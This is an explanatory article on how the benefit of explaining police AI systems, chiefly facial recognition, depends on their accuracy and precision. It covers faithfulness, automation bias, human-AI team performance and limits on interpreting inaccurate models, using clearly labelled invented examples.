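# How the benefit of explaining an AI system depends on its accuracy, and what this means for police use

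## What do accuracy and explanation mean for an AI system used by police?

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to pick wanted people out of a crowd, find weapons in large collections of images and estimate who is at risk of violence. The system produces an output, such as an alert or a risk score, and an officer decides what to do about it. Many of these systems run on neural networks, models with up to billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like a rulebook. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to give people some account of why such a system produced its output.

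An explanation can give an officer good reason to act on a correct output or expose a wrong one, but it can also make a wrong output more believable. Which of these happens depends partly on how often the system is right, and that is hard to establish.

### Right and wrong outputs

Correct and incorrect results are easiest to count in live facial recognition. The software compares each face in a video feed with a watchlist of photographs, computes a similarity score, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. An alert for a person on the list is a true positive, and an alert for anyone else is a false positive. A person on the list who walks past without an alert is a false negative, and anyone else who does so is a true negative.

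In an invented example, a camera system checks 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others.

| | System flags the face | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 9 true positives | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Not wanted | about 100 false positives | about 99,890 true negatives | 99,990 |

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases, here 99.9%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 9 out of about 109, or 8%. An officer who stops everyone the system flags will stop about eleven people by mistake for every wanted person.

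The gap comes from the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all the cases checked. Only 1 face in 10,000 belongs to a wanted person, so even a tiny error rate among everybody else swamps the handful of correct alerts. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of wanted people the system finds and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

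If the same crowd contained 1,000 wanted people, the same software would make 900 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. Precision would rise to 90%, while accuracy would fall slightly, to 99.8%. A useless system can also be more accurate than a working one. In the original crowd, a camera that was switched off would flag nobody and be 99.99% accurate.

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, illustrates its definitions with the same two rates as the example. It distinguishes true, false and missed alerts, and it treats "accuracy" as a pair of rates, the share of passing watchlist members who trigger a correct alert and the number of false alerts as a share of everyone who passes. Neither rate is precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) advises keeping false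 alerts to 1 in 1,000 passers-by or fewer in most scenarios, but a system at that limit can still produce mostly wrong alerts if few people on the watchlist pass by.

A higher threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more wanted people. The miss rate is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past undetected. Forces estimate it by putting their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

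All these figures describe only the cases they were measured on. A developer's test images may be sharper than those captured on a high street on a wet evening, or show different people. Operational accuracy is accuracy on the cases, data and conditions of real use. The College of Policing tells forces to treat published laboratory tests as a starting point and to test their own algorithm on realistic data.

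### What an officer would see as an explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, so a coloured picture and a long manual both count. An explanation need not be true or even intelligible, because the report treats those as separate properties.

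*Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), from the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency, sorts methods for explaining AI systems into four groups. It is useful to treat text from a language model as a fifth group.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. For example, a short decision tree for ranking domestic-violence calls might use three questions: whether anyone has called from the address before, whether the caller mentioned a weapon, and whether there are children in the house. The officer can see which branch the case followed and check each answer against the file. But many police tasks are too hard for such a model. Zocholl and colleagues note that a decision tree may match a neural network on a simple task but cannot handle noisy, high-dimensional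 data, and matching faces in video involves such data. Claims that a model is interpretable also need checking. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that researchers had treated attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs above others, as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on this.

When nobody can read a model directly, its output has to be explained after the fact, or "post-hoc". One approach is to alter the input and watch how the output changes. A program covers each patch of the photograph in turn, runs the system again and records how far the score moves. The officer sees a heatmap over the face, with warm colours where covering a patch made a difference. This works on any system that accepts repeated queries, though one explanation takes many runs. With written records, the same approach can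 produce a sentence. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan had their income been above $3,000.

Back-propagation methods also produce a heatmap, but by tracing the output back through the network's intermediate results to the pixels. This takes little computing but requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the vendor of a commercial product may not provide. Zocholl and colleagues show four heatmaps for the same image, model and output, two made by altering the input and two by back-propagation, and the four differ significantly. They see no theoretical solution to this disagreement in sight. Practitioners run several methods or choose the one they prefer.

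Documentation describes the system as a whole, including its training data, testing and intended purpose. An officer would encounter it more often in a training course than on the street. Officers can use it to learn what the system is for, but not why the system flagged a particular person.

Language models that accept images can now write the explanation in prose, which is easier to take in than a heatmap. *VerLM* (2026) describes a model built for pairs of face photographs, which gives either a short summary of the key factors or a longer account of the differences. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) includes an example of what an officer might read, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The answer is that the faces match. It cites a broad forehead, a prominent jawline and a similar nose, and attributes the remaining differences to camera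 angle and lighting.

### Who wants one, and for what

An officer who receives an alert has to decide, perhaps within seconds, whether to approach someone. The person the officer stops wants to know why it happened and how to challenge it. The Europol paper argues that an explanation is worth most to a person whom the system has flagged wrongly. A developer can use a detailed explanation to find faults in the model. Auditors rely on documentation to check whether the force and its supplier have followed the rules, and a court has to decide how much weight to give the output as evidence. These needs conflict. Martens and colleagues observe that a detailed explanation fit for a developer may overwhelm an ordinary user, while a simplified one may not meet a regulator's requirements.

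They also distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is a question about software, from "Why am I not creditworthy?", which is about the world. A person affected by the decision will naturally treat the two as one. Similarly, when police stop someone after a face match, an explanation may show why the system flagged them without establishing whether they are the person on the watchlist.

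### Correct, faithful, convincing

Whether an AI system's output is correct, whether its explanation is faithful (reflects what the model actually did), and whether that explanation sounds convincing are separate questions. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it accompanies, and Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the prediction, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

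A hypothetical case shows the difference between accuracy and explanation. Suppose a face recognition system has wrongly learned to match people by their glasses, and it flags a man at a station because his frames resemble those in a watchlist photograph.

- He is the wanted man, but the accompanying text cites a scar that neither picture shows. The output is correct. The explanation is unfaithful, since the glasses did the work, and it convinces nobody.
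- He is somebody else, and a heatmap lights up the frames and leaves the rest of the face cold. The explanation is faithful and the output is wrong. An officer who sees that the match rests on a pair of glasses has little reason to believe it.
- He is somebody else, and the text fluently describes the same eye spacing, the same bridge of the nose, the same jaw. It is convincing, and it is neither correct nor faithful.

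Real systems produce cases close to these. Sony and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 on 10,000 pairs of images from a dataset with surveillance footage and extreme head angles. Even when the models' verdicts were right, their explanations often relied on facial features that the images did not support or that nobody could verify from them. When the researchers also gave GPT-4o the scores and decisions of dedicated face recognition software, it correctly rejected 98.6% of the pairs showing different people, but its explanations did not become consistently more faithful. The study compared the explanations with the images, not with the model's internal calculation, but an explanation that describes an ear that the image does not show can hardly reflect what the model used. A commercial face recognition product rejected every different-person pair in the same dataset and accepted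 99.69% of the same-person pairs, but offered no explanation beyond a number.

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the opposite failure. Google's open model Gemma gave photographs of two different people a similarity score of 0.92 out of 1, with the explanation that their eyes, nose and mouth were nearly identical. The features were indeed alike, and the researchers judged the explanation specific, coherent and grounded in the images. They picked out difficult pairs by hand, so the case shows that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

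An officer cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing requires running the model. One common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. In the station case, an analyst could edit out the glasses and check whether the system still reports a match. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, and they want researchers to measure the degree of faithfulness for a given model and task.

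An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. That might be tolerable in a quiz, but it is not in a courtroom. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge weighing a prediction of reoffending, because the judge would take it for the model's real reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that language models' persuasive text can hide a reliance on spurious correlations, which makes the problem more pressing.

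### Reliance and automation bias

What matters most in the end is reliance, meaning whether the officer follows or overrides the system's recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude, so an officer may distrust a system and follow it anyway. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is overriding a correct one. This distinction goes back to Parasuraman and Riley, who called the two errors misuse and disuse in 1997, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

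In the invented camera example, an officer who follows all 109 alerts is right 9 times, while one who dismisses them all is right 100 times but lets 9 wanted people go. Neither officer shows what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following the correct alerts and dismissing the false ones.

Experimenters often measure reliance on a system's advice by recording a person's own answer, showing them the advice, and then recording their final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when a person starts out right and switches to the system's wrong answer. It draws no conclusion when the person and the system agreed from the start. This method is poorly suited to live facial recognition because the alert comes first, so the officer has no independent answer to compare it with.

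Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of checking other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it from older automated systems, in which people act on incorrect advice or overlook problems that the system fails to flag. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system, and requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find this description useful in law but too simple as psychology. The Act makes the company that supplies the system responsible for enabling that awareness, but a supplier has little control over how a police force runs its shifts. The research they draw on finds causes in individuals,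 their motivation and their organisation, as well as in the system's design.

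## How does the value of an explanation depend on how often the system is right?

Zocholl and colleagues conclude that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations in policing. They base this on the value of an explanation to the person whom the system checks. The officer who acts on the output also uses explanations, and greater accuracy can make them either more or less valuable to the officer.

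### The person the system checks

The Europol researchers imagine a face recognition system that prompts officers to stop people and verify their identity. They classify the benefit of an explanation by whether the person is wanted and whether the system is right.

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person is not wanted | No identity check, no benefit (true negative) | Identity check, high perceived benefit (false positive) |
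| Person is wanted | Identity check, low benefit (true positive) | No identity check, no benefit (false negative) |

A fugitive knows why the police might stop them, so an explanation tells them little. Someone stopped by mistake would like to know what singled them out. People who walk past undisturbed are unlikely to ask for an explanation. The only large benefit is therefore for false positives, and a more accurate system produces fewer of them. Zocholl and colleagues call this comparison simplified.

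The inference holds if "more accurate" means fewer false alerts from the same crowd. The hypothetical camera system described earlier wrongly flags about 100 people out of 100,000. If its makers halve the false positive rate, about 50 people will be wrongly flagged and have reason to ask why. But if a police force buys the better software and then scans ten times as many faces, it will wrongly flag five times as many people as before.

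Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a particular stop is a mistake. The invented system was 99.9% accurate, but more than 90% of its flags were wrong. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is a better basis for estimating how many of the people officers stop will need an explanation.

The "no benefit" entry for a false negative depends on who gains from the error. A fugitive benefits when a camera misses them, but Zocholl and colleagues also mention systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of domestic violence, where the person missed is the one harmed. A woman whom the tool wrongly scores as low risk may lose protection. She has a strong interest in learning that the score left out, for example, threats she had reported to another force, but she may never ask, because nobody told her there was a score. A highly accurate tool can still make this error. If serious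 violence is rare, a tool that rates every caller as low risk is highly accurate, like the camera that was switched off.

The "low benefit" entry for a true positive seems the hardest to defend. A man whom the software matched correctly may still need to contest the match, for example if the prosecution wants to use it as evidence. Zocholl and colleagues cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear explanation so that they can challenge those decisions. It would make little sense to limit this right to cases where the system was wrong. When a person is stopped, nobody knows which cell of the table they belong in until the officer checks their identity.

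So the table is a reasonable guide to who would want an explanation if everyone already knew the truth, but it is much less useful for deciding who should get one.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations are useful to an officer if they lead to more correct decisions, which nobody can judge from the explanation alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has the case data and the system's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, because it adds no facts about the case. Any benefit must therefore come from the limits of real people, who may overlook something in a photograph until a heatmap draws their eye to it. Guo and colleagues note that the measured benefit can also be negative.

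Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases. Without an explanation, people decide correctly in a share *p* of the cases where the system is right and a share *q* of the cases where it is wrong. An explanation then makes people more likely to follow the system. Correct decisions rise by *g* percentage points when the system is right and fall by *h* points when it is wrong, because some people who would have caught the error now accept it.

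- Correct decisions without the explanation: *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*
- Correct decisions with the explanation: *a*(*p* + *g*) + (1 − *a*)(*q* − *h*)

Subtracting one from the other gives

net effect = *ag* − (1 − *a*)*h*.

The net effect is zero when *ag* = (1 − *a*)*h*, so the break-even accuracy is

*a* = *h* / (*g* + *h*).

A hypothetical explanation with *g* = 4 and *h* = 12 has a break-even accuracy of 12/16, or 75%. It lowers the share of correct decisions by 2.4 points if the system is right 60% of the time, and raises it by 3.2 points if the system is right 95% of the time. Only the ratio of *h* to *g* affects the break-even point, so a more persuasive explanation that doubles both has the same break-even point but twice the effect at any other accuracy.

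An explanation might also push people towards the system by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. Then *g* equals *h* and the net effect is *g*(2*a* − 1), which is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time, even if the explanation contains nothing useful about the case. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI system to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding heatmaps over the relevant words raised accuracy by about 10 points, while adding them over randomly chosen words raised it by about 7. People were poor at spotting deception without an explanation, so much of the gain most likely came from following the system more often.

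*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Fok and Weld, raises the same suspicion about a group of experiments in which people given explained AI advice did better than people working alone. The AI system was far more accurate than the people, and no team of person and AI did better than the system alone. Fok and Weld could not tell whether the explanations had improved anyone's judgement or merely convinced people to trust the system blindly. They ask whether a system that good should simply operate alone, since a person who accepts all its advice is hardly overseeing it. A police force that buys persuasive explanations for a very accurate system may well get better decisions, but it should not count the explanations as evidence of human oversight.

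When a system's accuracy is close to break-even, a persuasive explanation can change people's behaviour while barely changing the results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the recommendations were right about two-thirds of the time. Participants who also saw predicted outcomes seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations, but this didn't show in final accuracy, which a compensating effect kept between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions.

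### Explanations that expose errors

Other explanations give people grounds for doubt. In the station example, a heatmap that lit up only the man's glasses gave the officer a reason to dismiss the match. Let *c* be the gain in correct decisions, in percentage points, when the system is wrong and the explanation helps people notice. Let *f* be the loss when the system is right and the explanation makes people doubt it anyway. Then

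net effect = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*.

This is the earlier formula with the signs reversed, so the explanation now has a net benefit when the system's accuracy is below the break-even point, *c* / (*c* + *f*), instead of above it.

Suppose *c* = 20 and *f* = 2, so that the explanation is ten times as likely to expose an error as to make people reject a correct output. Over 1,000 cases, a system that is 70% accurate makes 300 errors. With the explanation, people catch 60 more of these errors but wrongly override 14 more correct outputs, a net gain of 46 correct decisions, or 4.6 percentage points. A system that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors. People catch 10 more of them but wrongly override 19 more correct outputs, a net loss of 9 correct decisions, or 0.9 points. The break-even accuracy is about 91%.

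In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people who can override a highly accurate system are often less accurate than the system alone, including when they judge whether two photographs show the same person. It suggests that people underestimate such systems and also want to contribute to decisions for which they are responsible. An explanation that gives them reasons to doubt the system gives them more opportunities to intervene.

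The following table applies the two invented explanations to systems of different accuracy.

| System accuracy | Effect of the persuasive explanation (*g* = 4, *h* = 12) | Effect of the error-exposing explanation (*c* = 20, *f* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.4 points | +6.8 points |
| 70% | −0.8 points | +4.6 points |
| 80% | +0.8 points | +2.4 points |
| 90% | +2.4 points | +0.2 points |
| 95% | +3.2 points | −0.9 points |

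People who work on explainable AI claim that accurate systems need explanations less, and also that explaining a poor model misleads people. Both claims can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they concern different effects. Explanations that expose errors help less as errors become rarer, while explanations that persuade people to accept the system's answers do the most damage when many of those answers are wrong. At 70% accuracy, a police force could gain 4.6 points or lose 0.8, depending on which of the two kinds of explanation it used.

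The same heatmap may persuade one officer and alert another, so *g* and *h* are averages over the people who use it. There is also some evidence that as one effect gets stronger, the other gets weaker. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better an explanation convinced users that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. One variant in that study was an exception. Most users found it helpful, and those who did were also the best at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

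An explanation can lead people to more correct decisions both when the system is right and when it is wrong, in which case it helps at every level of accuracy and has no break-even accuracy. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a result close to this. Explanations that showed similar examples helped people when the system was right and let them maintain their accuracy when it was wrong. An explanation could also harm decisions at every level of accuracy, by making wrong outputs look plausible and correct ones look odd.

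### What the formulas assume

The accuracy *a* must be measured on the cases where people use the explanation. In live facial recognition, officers see only the alerts, not the tens of thousands of faces that the system correctly ignored. So *a* is the system's accuracy on alerts, called precision, which is about 8% for the invented camera. At 8%, the persuasive explanation would lower the share of correct decisions about alerts by about 11 percentage points, and the error-exposing one would raise it by about 18. A supplier could truthfully advertise a system as highly accurate even if its precision were far below the break-even point for a persuasive explanation.

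The formulas also treat *g*, *h*, *c* and *f* as fixed when the system changes, but they probably change too. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to rely too much on highly capable systems and too little on weaker ones. If officers already follow 99% of the correct advice from a system that is 95% accurate, an explanation can add at most 1 point, so *g* cannot exceed 1. With *h* still at 12, the benefit of the persuasive explanation shrinks from 3.2 points to at most 0.35. The type of error may also change. A poor face recognition system may confuse people who look nothing alike, while a very good one may fail only on people who look almost identical. An explanation that exposes the obvious errors could be useless for the subtle ones, so *c* might fall as accuracy rises.

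Some explanations may have hardly any effect in either direction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no evidence that an explanation's effect depended on whether the preceding AI prediction was correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations led people to follow correct advice more often, but did not detect a different effect on wrong advice. The formulas show what follows from given values of *g* and *h*, which researchers have to measure experimentally for each task.

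A single accuracy threshold is unlikely to work for all tasks. According to a rule of thumb from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, automated aids tend to lose their benefit when they are right less than about 70% of the time. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) describes a fault-detection system with about that accuracy. People who saw its explanations made fewer errors than people who worked alone or saw only its output, and the last two groups did not differ. The 70% rule also concerns whether to use an aid at all, not whether to explain it.

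Finally, the formulas count every wrong decision equally. Among police alerts, a wrong decision when the system is right means letting a wanted person go, and a wrong decision when it is wrong means stopping someone by mistake. If a mistaken stop is *k* times as bad as a missed suspect, the break-even accuracy becomes

*a* = *kh* / (*g* + *kh*).

If a force considers a mistaken stop three times as bad, the share of alerts that must be correct for the persuasive explanation rises from 75% to 90%. A force searching for somebody who poses an immediate threat to life might set *k* at one-third, which would lower the threshold to 50%. These weights are judgements about policing that experiments cannot settle. Schoeffer and colleagues show that their analysis can also weight following wrong advice more heavily than overriding correct advice, which changes the range of possible results.

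### Following advice without telling right from wrong

The net-effect formulas measure the change an explanation causes, but not whether the person adds anything to the system. Explanations could improve officers' decisions and still leave a force doing worse than if its officers had always followed the system. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework addresses this for yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the recommendation first and then follows or overrides it, much as an officer responds to an alert.

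Their central example is a system that is right 70% of the time. A person who follows everything is also right 70% of the time, and a person who overrides everything is right 30% of the time. Now suppose someone follows 70% of the advice. That sounds like a sensible match to the system's accuracy, but if the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the 70% they follow is a random selection. Out of every 100 recommendations:

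| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| System is right (70) | 49 correct decisions | 21 wrong decisions |
| System is wrong (30) | 21 wrong decisions | 9 correct decisions |

The person makes 49 + 9 = 58 correct decisions, 12 fewer than the system alone. In general, if *A* is the share of advice that someone follows without any ability to discriminate, the expected accuracy is

*A* × *a* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *a*).

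If the system is right more than half the time, the person's accuracy rises steadily with *A* and reaches the system's own accuracy only when the person follows everything. Each extra point of *A* adds 2*a* − 1 points of accuracy, as derived above for an explanation that persuades equally in both directions. Such an explanation can bring people closer to the system's accuracy, but on average it cannot take them past it.

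To do better than the system, a person must override the right recommendations and not too many of them. A system that is 90% accurate makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations. Someone who overrides 20 recommendations will at best correct all 10 errors and reverse 10 correct ones, which leaves 90 correct. They can beat the system only by overriding fewer than 20, which means following more than 80% of its recommendations. A system that is 70% accurate makes 30 errors, so a person must override fewer than 60 recommendations and follow more than 40%. In general, the share a person follows must exceed 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the system's accuracy. Exceeding this threshold makes an improvement possible, but to achieve one, the person must also override more wrong recommendations than correct ones.

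This gives a police force a quick way to check whether its staff could be more accurate than a system. If a tool for sorting seized images is 90% accurate and staff reject a quarter of its outputs, the staff must be less accurate than the tool, however experienced they are. The check does not apply to alerts that are mostly false, because Schoeffer and colleagues consider only systems that are right more than half the time.

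The framework also shows why a rise in people's accuracy is weak evidence of what an explanation did. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half the advice of a 70%-accurate system at random, and so are right half the time. Two different interventions could each raise their accuracy to 60%. One makes people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct, so they catch every error but also reject a lot of good advice. The other makes them follow 90% of the advice and override only correct recommendations.

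The intervention that makes people more sceptical has *c* = 50 and *f* of about 7, and the one that makes them more compliant has *g* of about 36 and *h* = 50. Both add 10 points at 70% accuracy. If the same effects carried over to a system that was only 55% accurate, perhaps because the cameras at a new site were worse, the sceptical intervention would add almost 19 points and the compliant one would lose about 3. At 90% accuracy, the sceptical intervention would lose more than a point and the compliant one would add 27. A force that hears of a successful trial should therefore ask how often people followed correct and wrong advice, because it can't predict the gain at a different accuracy from the overall gain alone.

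Real participants can do badly by this standard. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the system was about 67% accurate. With one type of explanation, participants followed 86% of the system's recommendations and were right 61.5% of the time. Of every 100 recommendations, they overrode about 10 correct ones and only 4 wrong ones, roughly what they would have done by choosing at random which ones to override. Schoeffer and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people followed a larger share of the advice than was correct. But these participants would have been right more often if they had followed all of it. Telling them to be more sceptical, without helping them to recognise errors, would probably have made their decisions worse.

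Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance causes this sort of confusion. A team that does worse than its AI system seems to trust it too little, but counting the team's errors often shows that most came from accepting wrong advice. The paper proposes separating the loss caused by following the system too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions. This distinction matters for explanations because the two losses have different remedies. Telling officers how accurate the system is may correct how often they follow it, but it will not show them which alerts are wrong.

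In small trials, people can also beat a system by luck. If someone follows a random 7 out of 10 recommendations from a system that got 7 right, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18% chance that the person will score higher than the system. If someone follows a random 95 out of 100 recommendations from a system that got 60 right, the chance is about 31%. An officer who accepts nearly every recommendation can therefore appear to improve on the system without being able to spot its errors.

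### Limits on human-AI teams

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI system together decide more accurately than either would alone. People often keep a human in the loop in the hope of achieving this. Recent theory describes the conditions it requires.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study decisions in which people form their own opinion before seeing the system's. They assume that nobody changes an answer the system agrees with. They prove that if the system is more accurate than the person, the team is more accurate than the system alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the system and keep their own answer. This is because the team gains a correct decision in each such case if the system was wrong, and loses one if it was right.

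They then examined seven datasets from studies of doctors. In three, the doctors and the AI system together were more accurate than either alone, and in all three the doctors were slightly more accurate than the system on their own. In the other four, the system was more accurate, and the doctors failed the test. For instance, radiologists reading knee scans were 76% accurate alone, the system was 80% accurate, and together they were 77% accurate. When the radiologists kept their own answer despite the system disagreeing, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times.

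Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that doctors kept their own answers in the wrong cases. The radiologists kept their original answer in 440 of their 507 disagreements with the system, so they rarely deferred to it. Doctors in the other three unsuccessful datasets also kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements. Since the system was right in 56% of its disagreements with the radiologists, even an explanation that persuaded them to switch more often regardless of the case would have helped, but it could not have raised their accuracy above the system's accuracy of 80%.

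Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that using confidence to decide who should prevail does not guarantee good results. They consider parties whose confidence is well calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time. Two ways to combine their predictions are to average them or to defer to whichever party is more confident. They prove that any fixed rule of this type will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it effectively always defers to the same one. A party that is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident may be right much less often on the cases where the other party disagrees.

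The exception is that one party can safely make the decisions if the other overrides only errors that are beyond doubt, as when the watchlist photograph shows a man in his seventies and the person at the barrier is a teenager. In the formula for error-exposing explanations, *f* is then zero, so the net effect is never negative, whatever the accuracy. An explanation that helps officers see only unmistakable errors therefore remains safe to use as the system improves, though its benefit is modest. Peng and colleagues add that people can go further if they learn from data how the two parties' errors relate, for example by finding out which kinds of image officers tend to judge correctly when the software is wrong.

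*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines how the overlap between a person's errors and a system's errors affects what they gain by working together. It analyses rules that combine their answers using how confident each is. When the errors overlap beyond a certain limit, no such rule can beat the better party, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both are close to guessing. In data on 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models, teams below the limit gained 4.2 points on average over the better party, while teams above it gained 0.3, which was indistinguishable from zero. The paper's simple formula for the limit holds only when both parties are not much better than chance, so it can't be used to calculate the limit for accurate police software.

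The principle still applies to a face match. If two men look so alike that the software confuses them, an officer comparing the same two photographs may well confuse them too. An explanation could make these shared errors more common by directing the officer's attention to the features that misled the software. These limits apply only to combining answers that the person and the system already have. An officer who asks the man for his name and checks his documents gathers new evidence, and can correct an error that neither the officer nor the software could have found in the photographs.

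## What can an explanation of an inaccurate model show?

A police analyst may want an explanation to learn what makes burglary more likely, or why a weapon detector keeps failing, rather than to assess a particular alert. An explanation of an inaccurate model is a bad guide to burglary, because it describes what the model has learned, which may have little to do with what burglars do. But it can still show what is wrong with the model.

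### The model and the world

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) identifies two places where errors can enter. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data, which developers usually measure by testing it on new cases. Descriptive accuracy, essentially another name for faithfulness, is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. An explanation is informative about the world only if both are high.

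Suppose a police force wants to know which homes burglars choose. It records five features of 100 homes that were burgled last year and 100 that were not. About half of all homes have each feature, and the five are unrelated to one another. Only one feature, having a neighbour who had a recent break-in, has any real connection with burglary. It applies to 53% of burgled homes and 47% of other homes.

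The model gives each feature points equal to the percentage of burgled homes that have it minus the percentage of other homes that have it. The model adds those points to a home's score if the home has the feature and subtracts them if it does not. It predicts a burglary if the total is above zero. The force builds Model A from one sample of 200 homes and Model B from another 200 homes in the same town.

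| Feature | True difference | Model A: points (rank) | Model B: points (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall hedge | 0 | +11 (1) | −6 (3) |
| Corner plot | 0 | +8 (2) | +2 (5) |
| Neighbour recently burgled | +6 | +5 (3) | +7 (2) |
| Bus stop nearby | 0 | −3 (4) | +10 (1) |
| Garage | 0 | −2 (5) | −4 (4) |

In samples this small, about a third of irrelevant features will show a difference of 7 points or more by chance. Model A is right about 56% of the time on the homes it was trained on. On new homes, half of which were burgled, Models A and B are each right about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

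The list of points for Model A is a completely faithful explanation, because the points are the whole calculation. Tall hedges affect its predictions more than any other feature. But an analyst who reads the list as causes of burglary might advise residents to cut their hedges, while one who reads Model B's list in the same way would conclude that hedges protect a home and bus stops endanger it. The neighbour's break-in is the only feature with any predictive value, but it isn't at the top of either list. Even that may not be a cause, since the two homes may back on to the same unlit alley.

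In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn against interpreting models that generalise badly. They write that most methods describe the model, so an interpretation used to learn about the process behind the data can only be as good as the model. The methods also don't show when a model generalises badly. In one simulation, they included an input that had no effect on the outcome and trained a new model on each of ten samples of 100 data points. The input's apparent effect varied from model to model, so anyone who trained only one could have mistaken noise for a finding. They recommend repeating the analysis on several trained models. Murdoch and colleagues similarly advise against trusting interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when trained on slightly less data.

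An explanation of an inaccurate model can still be useful. If the force collected data on 10,000 homes, the differences due to luck would shrink to about 1 point, and the neighbour's 6 points would stand out. The model would still be right only about 53% of the time, because burglary depends mostly on things the five features do not capture. But its ranking of the features would be stable and would correctly identify the informative one. Murdoch and colleagues accept that explanations of models with modest accuracy can be useful if somebody checks them against outside evidence, such as another experiment.

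People, including researchers, often mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) observes that XAI explains the model by default, although companies commonly market it for decisions about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) examines methods that give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. It reports that published papers have used these shares to claim that one factor matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard method of this kind supports that claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose.

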